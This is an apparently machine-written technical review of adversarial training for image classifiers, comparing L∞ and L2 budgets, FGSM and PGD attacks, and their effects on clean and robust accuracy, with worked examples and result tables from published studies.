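# Comparing adversarial training budgets, norms and attacks: effects on clean accuracy and robustness

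## What adversarial training does and which choices are compared

Adversarial training teaches a classifier, usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, to keep answering correctly when someone has deliberately altered its input. During training, an attack algorithm alters each image to make the network misclassify it, and the network then learns from the altered image with its correct label. Researchers have studied the method mostly on small image datasets, especially MNIST (greyscale handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks). Anyone who uses it has to choose how large the alterations may be, how to measure their size, and how much computation to use in finding them. Robust networks are usually less accurate on ordinary images, and how much less depends on these choices.

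### Adversarial examples and the two norms

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made one for GoogLeNet, a leading image network at the time, by shifting every input value by 0.007. The change was invisible to a person, but the network misclassified the image. They argued that such small changes work because networks behave, locally, much like weighted sums. In a sum over n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m, an attacker can change the total by εmn by shifting each input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. The effect grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε, and even a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Random noise of the same size changes the total far less because its contributions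 mostly cancel.

Calling an alteration "slight" requires a measure of size. Let δ be the perturbation, the list of changes to the input values. The L∞ norm of δ is the largest absolute change in the list. The L2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. For a four-pixel image and δ = (0.03, −0.04, 0, 0), the L∞ norm is 0.04 and the L2 norm is √(0.0009 + 0.0016) = 0.05. For δ = (0.04, −0.04, 0.04, 0.04), the L∞ norm is still 0.04, but the L2 norm is 0.08. Under an L∞ limit, the attacker can change every pixel by up to the limit, whereas under an L2 limit, the attacker must choose between small changes to many pixels and large changes to a few.

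The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation size allowed, and the threat model is the set of all perturbations within that budget. This set forms a box around the image under L∞ and a ball under L2. The same ε allows very different attacks in the two norms, so budgets need converting before comparison. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, but many papers count in steps of 1/255, so their "ε = 8" means 8/255, or about 0.031.

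### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for network weights θ that make the average loss small, the loss L(θ, x, y) being a number that grows as the network's output for input x gets further from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

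The inner maximization is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches the perturbations allowed by the threat model for the one that gives the highest loss. The outer minimization adjusts the weights to reduce the loss at those worst-case points. The order matters because the attacker chooses the perturbation after the weights are set and knows what they are.

Each training step attacks a batch of images using the current weights, computes the gradient of the loss at the attacked images, and updates the weights with it. Treating the attacked images as ordinary data in this way would be justified by Danskin's theorem, under which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the maximising point, but the theorem does not strictly apply. Networks have points where no derivative exists, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experimental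 evidence that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, which it would not do if the gradients pointed the wrong way.

They also checked how good the approximate maxima were. For a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they started a gradient attack from 100,000 random points in the box around each image, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This is decent evidence, but as they conceded, a gradient search cannot rule out an isolated peak that gradients do not lead to. The loss that any attack reaches is a lower bound on the true maximum, so a network that resists one attack may still fail against a better one.

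### FGSM and PGD, step by step

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient here is with respect to the image, not the weights, and its sign gives the direction in which changing each pixel raises the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), derives the rule as the allowed step that correlates best with the gradient. Under L∞ each pixel has its own limit, so this step changes every pixel by the full amount allowed. It would be the exact worst case if the loss were a linear function of the image, but for a network it is an estimate based on the slope at one point.

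Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α, recomputes the gradient after each, and returns to the threat model whenever a step has left it. (The name says descent, although the attack climbs the loss.) In the form that *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) gives, the L∞ version steps along the sign and then clips each entry:

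$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\,\varepsilon]}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t)\right), \qquad g_t = \nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)$$

The L2 version divides the gradient by its length, takes the step, and shrinks the result if it is too long:

$$\delta' = \delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\|g_t\|_2}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \begin{cases}\delta' & \text{if } \|\delta'\|_2 \le \varepsilon\\[2pt] \varepsilon\,\delta'/\|\delta'\|_2 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

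Both versions also clip the altered image to the range from 0 to 1 so that its pixel values remain valid. FGSM is the L∞ version with a single step of size α = ε, starting from δ = 0.

PGD usually starts at a random point inside the threat model because, as the tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* explains, a network trained only on attacks that start from the clean image can end up with shallow, uninformative gradients at that image and steep ones right beside it. Under L∞, each pixel's starting perturbation is drawn uniformly from −ε to ε. Under L2, the attack library Torchattacks draws a random direction and a random length up to ε.

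The step size α has to be chosen together with the number of steps. A pixel perturbation that starts at −ε has to move 2ε to reach +ε, so *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used 40 steps of 2ε/40 with a random start, and of ε/40 without one. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) sets α to ε/4, which covers the full 2ε in eight steps. *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators* (2025) notes that under L2, α is roughly the L2 length of a step, so an α tuned for one norm does not carry over to the other. The L2 training example in MadryLab's *robustness package* uses ε = 0.5 and a step size of 1.5. Because that step is longer than the ball's diameter, every step lands outside the ball and the attack projects it back onto the surface.

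A toy case shows what the extra steps buy. Take a two-pixel image x = (0.50, 0.50), a classifier with two classes, and ε = 0.10. Suppose that near x the loss is

$$L = 0.55 + 1.5\,\delta_1 + 0.5\,\delta_2 - 10\,\delta_1\delta_2$$

so that its gradient is (1.5 − 10δ₂, 0.5 − 10δ₁). With two classes and the usual cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class), the classifier errs once the loss passes ln 2, about 0.693. The clean image has loss 0.55, and the classifier gets it right.

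The gradient is (1.5, 0.5). Both entries are positive, so FGSM raises both pixels by 0.10, and the image becomes (0.60, 0.60). The loss rises to 0.65, which is not enough to change the model's answer.

Suppose PGD uses α = 0.06 and starts from zero, which keeps the arithmetic short. The first step gives δ = (0.06, 0.06), where the gradient is (0.9, −0.1). The second entry has changed sign because raising the second pixel no longer increases the loss once the first has gone up. The next step gives (0.12, 0.00), and clipping reduces this to (0.10, 0.00). The loss is now 0.70, and the classifier gets the image wrong. Two more steps would reach (0.10, −0.10), where the loss is 0.75, the highest in the box.

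| Attack, ε = 0.10 | Final δ | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 0.550 | right |
| FGSM, L∞ | (0.10, 0.10) | 0.650 | right |
| PGD, 2 steps, L∞ | (0.10, 0.00) | 0.700 | wrong |
| PGD, 2 steps, L2 | (0.099, 0.013) | 0.692 | right |
| PGD, 3 steps, L2 | (0.100, −0.004) | 0.702 | wrong |

### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specific attack, norm and test budget, and the figure can't be interpreted without all three. With the same norm and budget, the model classifies the toy image correctly under FGSM but not under two-step PGD. If the two-step attack uses L2 instead, the model classifies the image correctly again. If ε shrinks to 0.05 under L∞, the loss cannot exceed 0.625 anywhere in the box, so no attack can succeed.

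Real networks show the same spread. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with PGD at 8/255 under L∞. At that budget, it classified 50.0% of images correctly against 7 PGD steps and 45.8% against 20. It classified 86.0% correctly when they computed the 7-step perturbations on a separate copy of the network trained only on clean images. All three figures are "accuracy under PGD at 8/255". The lowest is the most informative, because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so measured robust accuracy can only be too high. More steps take more compute, and *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) reports that an accurate estimate may need thousands.

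A budget can also be too large to be meaningful. An attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same flat grey, which no classifier can label. Mądry and colleagues raised this objection to a 2015 paper by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. That paper tested only with FGSM, which did not find the grey image.

### From FGSM training to PGD training

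Researchers knew before 2014 that training on adversarial examples could help, but finding each example took a slow optimisation. FGSM made finding them much faster. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of the losses on clean and FGSM images, recomputing the FGSM images as the weights changed. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained with random noise of the same size still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the FGSM examples, depending on the kind of noise.

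Clean error also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and they presented the method partly as a way to improve ordinary accuracy. This improvement has not turned out to be general. The tutorial *From adversarial examples to training robust models* reports a similar gain on MNIST and attributes it to the dataset.

The 17.9% measured resistance to the very kind of attack used in training. Three years later Mądry and colleagues trained networks on clean, FGSM and PGD examples and tested each with both attacks. These are their results for the wider of two CIFAR-10 networks, with every attack at 8/255 under L∞:

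| Trained on | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, FGSM | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples (7 steps) | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

FGSM training leads by 39 points under FGSM attack, but does slightly worse than no defence under PGD. The FGSM-trained network also scores higher on FGSM-attacked images than on clean ones, which is a warning sign. Mądry and colleagues explained that FGSM produces a narrow set of examples, which the network can fit without becoming robust in the rest of the box. They added that the failure depends on ε, because at smaller budgets the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same examples as PGD. When the failure appears suddenly during training, it is called catastrophic overfitting. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) describes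 the same pattern, with FGSM accuracy rising above clean accuracy while PGD accuracy collapses.

### What to vary and what to hold fixed

The choices compared are the training budget, the norm, and the number of gradient steps used to create each training example. The rest of the training setup must stay fixed because changing it can affect the results just as much. In the 2017 experiments, making the PGD-trained network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3% with no change to the attack.

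*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) illustrates what "the rest" includes. It reimplemented more than twenty training methods in one codebase with the same architecture, optimiser, learning-rate schedule, number of passes through the data, batch size and image augmentation. It allowed no extra training data, ran three random seeds per method, and kept whichever saved version of each network did best against PGD-10 on held-out images. Under those rules, plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 scored 42.5% against 50-step PGD, whereas the 2017 network had scored zero against 20 steps. The two networks differ in several ways, but the rule for choosing the saved version probably accounts for much of the gap, since it can keep the weights from before a collapse. Smaller details also matter, such as weight averaging, which tests a running average of the weights instead of the last ones. It raised PGD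 training from 44.3% to 50.5% under AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks.

Every model also has to be tested with the same attack, norm and budget, even when the training budgets differ. Otherwise, a network trained and tested at 4/255 can look more robust than one trained and tested at 8/255 merely because it faced a weaker attack in testing.

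## Making L∞ and L2 budgets comparable

With an L∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.5 each. With the same budget under L2, the attacker can change one value by 0.5, or all of them by 0.009 each. Comparing L∞ training with L2 training therefore requires a rule for matching their budgets. Several rules exist, and on CIFAR-10 the matching budgets they give differ by a factor of up to 55.

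### How far apart the two norms can be

Suppose a perturbation δ changes d input values and the largest absolute change is M, so that its L∞ norm is M. The sum of squared changes includes M², so the L2 norm is at least M. None of the d squares exceeds M², so the sum is at most dM² and the L2 norm is at most √d·M. Together:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \;\le\; \|\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

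The L2 and L∞ norms are equal when only one value changes. For an image with d values, the L2 norm reaches its maximum of √d times the L∞ norm when every value changes by the same amount, as in FGSM. MNIST images are greyscale, so d is 28 × 28 = 784. Colour images have three values per pixel, so d is 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 for ImageNet (a large photograph collection) at its usual resolution.

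| Dataset | d | √d | L2 length if every value changes by 8/255 | Change per value if an L2 length of 0.5 is spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 28.0 | 0.88 | 4.6/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 pixels | 150,528 | 388.0 | 12.17 | 0.3/255 |

The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are 8/255 under L∞ and 0.5 under L2. A full L∞ perturbation, which changes every value by 8/255, has an L2 norm about 3.5 times the L2 budget. But the L2 attacker may change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L∞ limit, so neither threat model contains the other. The ratio of the full L∞ perturbation's L2 norm to the L2 budget can be larger on MNIST. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) used budgets of 0.3 under L∞ and 2 under L2, where a full L∞ perturbation has an L2 norm of 8.4, or 4.2 times the L2 budget.

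Actual L∞ attacks come close to the upper limit. In *Not So Robust after All*, Garaev, Rasheed and Khan (2024) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at 0.03 under L∞ and at 0.25 under L2, kept the perturbations that caused errors, and divided the L2 norm of each by its L∞ norm. Against an ordinarily trained network, the ratio for the L∞ attack ran from 43.6 to 55.4, the maximum possible. Those perturbations had L2 norms of 1.3 to 1.7, at least five times the L2 budget. For the L2 attack the ratio ran from 4.6 to 14.4, so it put much of its change into relatively few pixel values, some of which moved by more than 0.03.

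Garaev and colleagues concluded that L∞ perturbations are much harder to resist than L2 perturbations that look similar to a person. They also questioned the customary budgets. That second point seems more useful, because when one attack makes changes five times as long as the other's, its greater success may have little to do with the norm.

### What each budget buys the attacker

Length is only a rough guide to danger, because some directions raise the loss more than others. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For small perturbations, the loss rises by roughly the sum of the products gᵢδᵢ. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that the best L∞ perturbation raises the loss by about ε∞‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and the best L2 perturbation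 raises it by about ε₂‖g‖₂. The two budgets do equal damage when

$$\frac{\varepsilon_2}{\varepsilon_\infty} = \frac{\|g\|_1}{\|g\|_2}$$

This ratio also lies between 1 and √d. It is 1 if the loss depends on a single input value and √d if it depends equally on all of them. If the gradient entries are roughly normally distributed around zero, the ratio is about 0.8√d, and on CIFAR-10 an L∞ budget of 8/255 would match an L2 budget of about 1.4. But gradients vary between images and networks, and adversarial training changes them, so a ratio that suits one network may be wrong for another. The formula also assumes a nearly linear loss, which becomes less realistic as budgets grow.

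### Rules for matching budgets

Most rules don't use the gradient and instead hold a simpler quantity equal. The table gives the L2 budget that each rule pairs with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The two training-based rows are interpolated between budgets that Kang, Sun and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 and on a 100-class subset of ImageNet in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019).

| Matched quantity | L2 budget, CIFAR-10 | L2 budget, ImageNet at 224 pixels |
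|---|---|---|
| Nominal ε (largest L2 ball inside the L∞ box) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Volume | 0.84 | 5.9 |
| Robust accuracy after training | about 1.0 | about 6.3 |
| Clean accuracy after training | – | about 6.4 |
| Longest possible perturbation (smallest L2 ball around the box) | 1.74 | 12.2 |

A perturbation of L2 length ε has no entry larger than ε in magnitude, so the L2 ball fits inside the L∞ box of the same ε. The L∞ attacker can therefore use every perturbation available to the L2 attacker, and many more. Using the same nominal ε for both norms gives the L2-trained network a much easier test.

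Setting ε₂ = √d·ε∞ gives the L2 attacker the advantage, because the L2 ball then contains the whole L∞ box. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used this scaling because it keeps the typical change per value the same, along with the average ratio of image length to perturbation length. They suggested that it could correspond to a constant threshold of human perception. But the L2 attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of length 1.74 is just enough to turn one pixel from black to white, and on ImageNet a length of 12.2 is enough for 49 pixels.

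An early argument for preferring L∞ on MNIST compared the budgets unfairly. In 2015, Goodfellow noted that an L2 ball of radius 3.96 could contain both a natural 3 and a natural 7. He divided the radius by √784 to get an L∞ budget of 0.1414, found that the resulting box blocked such changes of class, and preferred L∞. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) objected that the box was bound to contain fewer images whose class had changed, because it fills only a tiny share of the ball, and that share shrinks exponentially as d grows. The paper added that comparing the box with the L2 ball inside it would be just as unfair to L∞.

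**Volume.** Fawzi and colleagues proposed giving the two sets equal volume, which for large d means

$$\varepsilon_2 \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi e}}\,\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon_\infty \approx 0.48\,\sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon_\infty$$

In the MNIST example, the L∞ budget would roughly double to 0.3. They still thought L∞ probably suited MNIST better, because its images are nearly black and white. In a toy task with grey sports balls, no two images differed by more than 0.11 in any value. An L∞ budget of 0.11 therefore allowed one sports ball to be turned into another, but the L2 ball of equal volume did not.

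In high dimensions, an L∞ box and an L2 ball of equal volume have almost no volume in common. A random point in the box has a length close to 0.58√d·ε∞, which is outside the ball. A random point in the ball has about 4% of its entries above ε∞, which puts it outside the box. Even sets that overlap heavily can yield different adversarial examples, because attackers do not choose points at random. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) shows this with the L1 norm, the sum of absolute changes. Most of the L1 ball lay inside the L∞ box in its experiments, but L1 attacks found very different adversarial examples from those of L∞ attacks.

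**Damage to an undefended network.** Another approach is to tune the budgets until both attacks reduce an undefended network's accuracy by the same amount. This accounts for the gradient, at least for that network. But undefended networks fail so easily that large differences between attacks disappear. In the experiments of Garaev and colleagues, the undefended network erred on 96% of images under the L∞ attack and 86% under the L2 attack. The gap was much wider for adversarially trained networks, at 52% and 8% for one trained under L2 and 44% and 10% for one trained under L∞. Matching on an undefended network works only at budgets small enough to leave it much of its accuracy.

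**Accuracy after training.** Kang and colleagues trained networks at a series of budgets in each norm, which makes it possible to look for pairs that cost the same clean accuracy. On the ImageNet subset, ordinary training gave 86.7%. These were the results after adversarial training, with their budgets converted to pixel values from 0 to 1:

| L∞ budget | Clean accuracy | L2 budget | Clean accuracy |
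|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 86.2% | 0.59 | 86.6% |
| 2/255 | 85.5% | 1.18 | 85.9% |
| 4/255 | 83.9% | 2.35 | 84.7% |
| 8/255 | 79.8% | 4.71 | 82.3% |
| 16/255 | 74.5% | 9.41 | 76.8% |
| 32/255 | 70.8% | 18.82 | 68.3% |

The clean accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 falls between those at L2 budgets of 4.71 and 9.41, and interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives a matching L2 budget of 6.4. For L∞ budgets from 1/255 to 16/255, the matching L2 budget is between 47% and 57% of the enclosing radius. At 32/255 it drops to about 32%, so no fixed conversion factor holds across these budgets, even within one dataset.

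Clean accuracy is a poor basis for matching budgets when it is also the outcome under study, because two methods matched on it cannot differ in it. Matching on it can still show which norm gives more robustness for the same loss of clean accuracy. The comparison is misleading when one of the training attacks is weak, because weak attacks reduce clean accuracy only slightly and are therefore matched at large budgets, which don't make them any better at finding adversarial examples. At the smallest budgets, the differences in clean accuracy are also only a few tenths of a point.

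Kang and colleagues calibrated budgets by robust accuracy. For each attack and test budget, they recorded the best accuracy that training against the same attack could achieve at any training budget. On CIFAR-10, this was 71.3% for L∞ at 8/255, against 79.6% and 67.3% for L2 at 0.63 and 1.25, so an L2 budget of about 1.0 would match L∞ at 8/255. The usual L2 budget of 0.5 corresponds to an L∞ budget of about 4/255, roughly half the 8/255 it is customarily paired with. These estimates depend on the setup. The attacks aimed at a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing any error, and training drew each perturbation's size at random between zero and the budget.

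Any rule for matching L∞ and L2 budgets still requires testing several budgets. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) recommend testing each attack over a range, from a budget at which training barely reduces accuracy to one at which accuracy drops substantially or the images would confuse a person. When they deliberately picked ranges of unequal strength from their results, some attacks looked stronger than they did in the full results. They therefore drew only conclusions that did not depend on exactly how the budgets were matched.

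### Clipping and the perturbation actually applied

All these rules concern the attacker's budget, which is the largest perturbation allowed. The applied perturbation can be smaller, because the altered image is clipped to the range from 0 to 1 and any clipping that changes a value shrinks the perturbation (Rauber and Bethge, 2020, *Fast Differentiable Clipping-Aware Normalization and Rescaling*). For example, if an attack adds (0.30, 0.40), which has L2 length 0.50, to two pixels at (0.95, 0.50), the first pixel can rise by only 0.05. The applied perturbation is then (0.05, 0.40), with length about 0.40.

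Multiplying the perturbation by a larger factor can restore its length but may also push more pixels to the edge of the range. Rauber and Bethge found how to calculate the right factor, η, directly. Each pixel's squared change grows in proportion to η² until the pixel reaches 0 or 1, then stays constant. The squared length plotted against η² is therefore a series of straight segments, and the algorithm finds the segment that contains the target length. In the example, η is 1.24, and the second pixel changes more to make up for the limit on the first. FGSM can't compensate this way under L∞, because the pixels that haven't reached a limit have already moved by the full ε.

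The effect of clipping depends on the images and the attack. Most MNIST pixels are exactly 0, so clipping cancels any change that would darken them. In the MNIST experiments in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026), FGSM perturbations with a budget of 8/255 would have had an L2 length of 0.88 without clipping, but averaged 0.67 with it. L2 perturbations with a budget of 0.5 averaged 0.38 after clipping. For colour photographs, *SparseFool* (2018) reports that clipping makes little difference to L2 and L∞ attacks, which spread small changes over almost every pixel, but matters a great deal for attacks that make large changes to a few pixels. Clipping reduced the success rate of one such attack to 13%.

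This is a reason to measure perturbations after clipping. One can also tune the budgets until the measured L2 lengths agree, but that favours the L2 attack over FGSM, because an L2 attack gets the largest first-order rise in loss for its L2 length. Measuring both in L∞ would favour FGSM for the same reason.

### A worked case: 48 small networks on MNIST

Ismalej and colleagues published enough measurements to compare several of these rules on the same networks. They mainly studied how adversarial training changes a network's internal representations, but they also reported the applied perturbation sizes and the accuracy of every type of network under every attack. They trained 48 small fully connected networks, each with two hidden layers, on 1,000 MNIST images for 50 epochs (passes through the data). They trained three of these on clean images only, and the other 45 on one each of the combinations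 of three attacks, five budget levels and three random seeds. They then tested each network against all three attacks on 1,000 test images, at its own budget level and with perturbations computed from its own gradients.

All the attacks take a single step from the clean image, and they differ only in how they scale the gradient:

$$\delta_{\mathrm{FGSM}} = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g), \qquad \delta_{L_2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad \delta_{\text{"}L_\infty\text{"}} = \varepsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_\infty}$$

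The last attack's label, "L∞", is misleading, since FGSM is already the standard single-step L∞ attack. This attack instead divides the gradient by its largest entry, so the input value with the largest gradient moves by ε and the others move by proportionally less. It stays inside the L∞ box but leaves most of the budget unused. Suppose one of 784 gradient entries is 1 and the rest are 0.1. FGSM then raises the loss by about 79ε, and the "L∞" attack by about 9ε. Before clipping, the "L∞" attack moves in exactly the same direction as the L2 attack, so it is an L2 attack whose step length varies from image to image.

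The measured sizes reflect this. FGSM and the "L∞" attack had the same nominal ε at every level, yet the FGSM perturbations were about four times as long:

| Level | ε, FGSM and "L∞" | ε, L2 | Mean L2 length, FGSM | Mean L2 length, L2 attack | Mean L2 length, "L∞" attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Low | 2/255 | 0.125 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Low | 4/255 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Medium | 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
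| High | 16/255 | 1.0 | 1.33 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Extreme High | 32/255 | 2.0 | 2.63 | 1.50 | 0.64 |

At the Medium level, an undefended network lost 0.232 of its accuracy under FGSM, 0.168 under the L2 attack and 0.055 under the "L∞" attack. Based on interpolation between levels, the L2 attack would need a budget of about 0.61, and the "L∞" attack about 23/255, to do the same damage as FGSM at 8/255.

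Matching the attacks on measured L2 length gives a different answer. At the Extreme High level, the "L∞" perturbations had an average L2 length of 0.64 and reduced the undefended network's accuracy by 0.380. By interpolation, an L2 attack of that length would reduce it by about 0.37, as expected of two attacks that share a direction. FGSM at the Medium level had a slightly greater length, 0.67, but reduced accuracy by only 0.232. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledged that they had matched nominal ε and suggested matching applied magnitude in future work. That would correct the weakness of the "L∞" attack, but if the magnitude were L2 length, FGSM would become the weakest of the three.

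The choice of attack also affects the ranking of the trained networks. These are the average accuracies at the Medium level:

| Trained on | Clean | Under FGSM | Under L2 attack | Under "L∞" attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.3% | 66.1% | 72.5% | 83.8% |
| FGSM | 90.9% | 80.4% | 80.2% | 87.8% |
| L2 attack | 90.8% | 78.5% | 79.6% | 87.3% |
| "L∞" attack | 89.9% | 74.6% | 77.1% | 85.5% |

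When each network faces only the attack it trained on, the "L∞"-trained networks lose the least accuracy, 4.4 points, compared with 10.5 for FGSM-trained networks and 11.2 for L2-trained networks. Under FGSM, however, they lose 15.3 points and rank last among the adversarially trained networks. At the Extreme High level, the "L∞"-trained networks lose 17.3 points to their own attack, less than half of what the L2-trained networks lose to theirs. But under FGSM their accuracy falls to 19.2%, compared with 53.3% for FGSM-trained networks and 48.5% for L2-trained networks.

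From the Medium level upwards, the "L∞"-trained networks have the lowest accuracy of the adversarially trained networks under every attack, including their own. They appear to lead only when losses are compared under attacks of different strength. Ismalej and colleagues recognised that the weak attack made these networks look better. They also found that attacks displaced these networks' internal representations the most, and presented this as a case where accuracy and internal geometry rank defences in opposite ways. However, when all the networks face the same FGSM attack, accuracy and displacement rank them in the same order at the three higher levels, with FGSM training first, L2 second and "L∞" last. Even those accuracies may be too high, because all three attacks take only one step.

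Clean accuracy mostly rose slightly with adversarial training. The undefended networks averaged 89.3%, and 13 of the 15 combinations of attack and budget did better:

| Level | FGSM-trained | L2-trained | "L∞"-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Low | 90.0% | 89.2% | 89.5% |
| Low | 90.7% | 89.8% | 89.5% |
| Medium | 90.9% | 90.8% | 89.9% |
| High | 90.7% | 91.6% | 90.9% |
| Extreme High | 85.9% | 89.7% | 91.4% |

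The networks had only 1,000 training images, so the altered copies probably helped them generalise, much as other image augmentation does. The gains were at most 2.3 points, and the standard deviation across the three seeds was 0.2 to 1.0 points, so the smaller gains may be noise. The one large drop, for FGSM at the highest budget, fits the known instability of single-step training with large budgets.

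Much of the apparent difference between the attacks' effects on clean accuracy seems to come from the size of the perturbations they applied. In the table, clean accuracy peaks at the Medium budget for FGSM training, at High for L2 training, and at Extreme High for "L∞" training, where FGSM-trained networks are less accurate than undefended ones. But the mean L2 lengths of the perturbations at those peaks are similar, at 0.67, 0.76 and 0.64. The peaks are approximate, because there are only three seeds, the budgets double at each level, and the FGSM results are nearly flat from Low to High.

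## Choosing the training budget

On CIFAR-10, raising the L∞ training budget towards 8/255 lowers clean accuracy and raises accuracy under strong attack. Clean accuracy falls slowly at first and faster as the budget grows, so the right budget depends on how often attacks will occur and how large they will be.

### What each increase costs and buys

The most useful evidence comes from tables that cross training budgets with test budgets. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained networks with PGD under L∞ at five budgets and tested each network at all five with 20-step PGD. These are the CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, with the best figure in each column in bold:

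| Training budget | Clean | Tested at 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **95.09%** | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
| 1/255 | 93.09% | **86.80%** | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | **79.28%** | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | **65.71%** | **43.10%** |

Training at 8/255 instead of on clean images costs 11.0 points of clean accuracy and buys 43.1 points of robust accuracy at 8/255. Most of that return comes early. The next table splits the change into steps and adds WideResNet-28-10, a network with about three times as many parameters:

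| Change in training budget | ResNet-18: clean points lost | Robust points gained at 8/255 | Gain per point lost | WideResNet: clean points lost | Robust points gained at 8/255 | Gain per point lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/255 | 2.00 | 20.50 | 10.3 | 0.70 | 14.12 | 20.2 |
| 1/255 to 2/255 | 1.98 | 8.18 | 4.1 | 1.45 | 14.17 | 9.8 |
| 2/255 to 4/255 | 2.60 | 7.89 | 3.0 | 2.31 | 11.50 | 5.0 |
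| 4/255 to 8/255 | 4.44 | 6.53 | 1.5 | 4.51 | 5.30 | 1.2 |

The budget steps in the table differ in size, so changes should be compared per 1/255 of added budget. By that measure, ResNet-18's loss of clean accuracy falls from 2.0 points at the start to 1.1 at the end, but its robustness gain falls much faster, from 20.5 points to 1.6. It therefore gains less robustness for each point of clean accuracy lost as the budget grows. The wider network keeps more clean accuracy at every budget, but on the last step its ratio of robustness gained to clean accuracy lost is no better than ResNet-18's.

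PGD-20 overstates the robustness of the model trained with the smallest budget. In Hou and Liu's tests at 8/255, the ResNet-18 trained at 1/255 has 20.5% accuracy under PGD-20 but only 7.1% under AutoAttack. Training at 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 gives AutoAttack accuracies of 18.0%, 26.8% and 31.3%. Doubling the training budget from 4/255 to 8/255 raises AutoAttack accuracy by 4.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.4 points.

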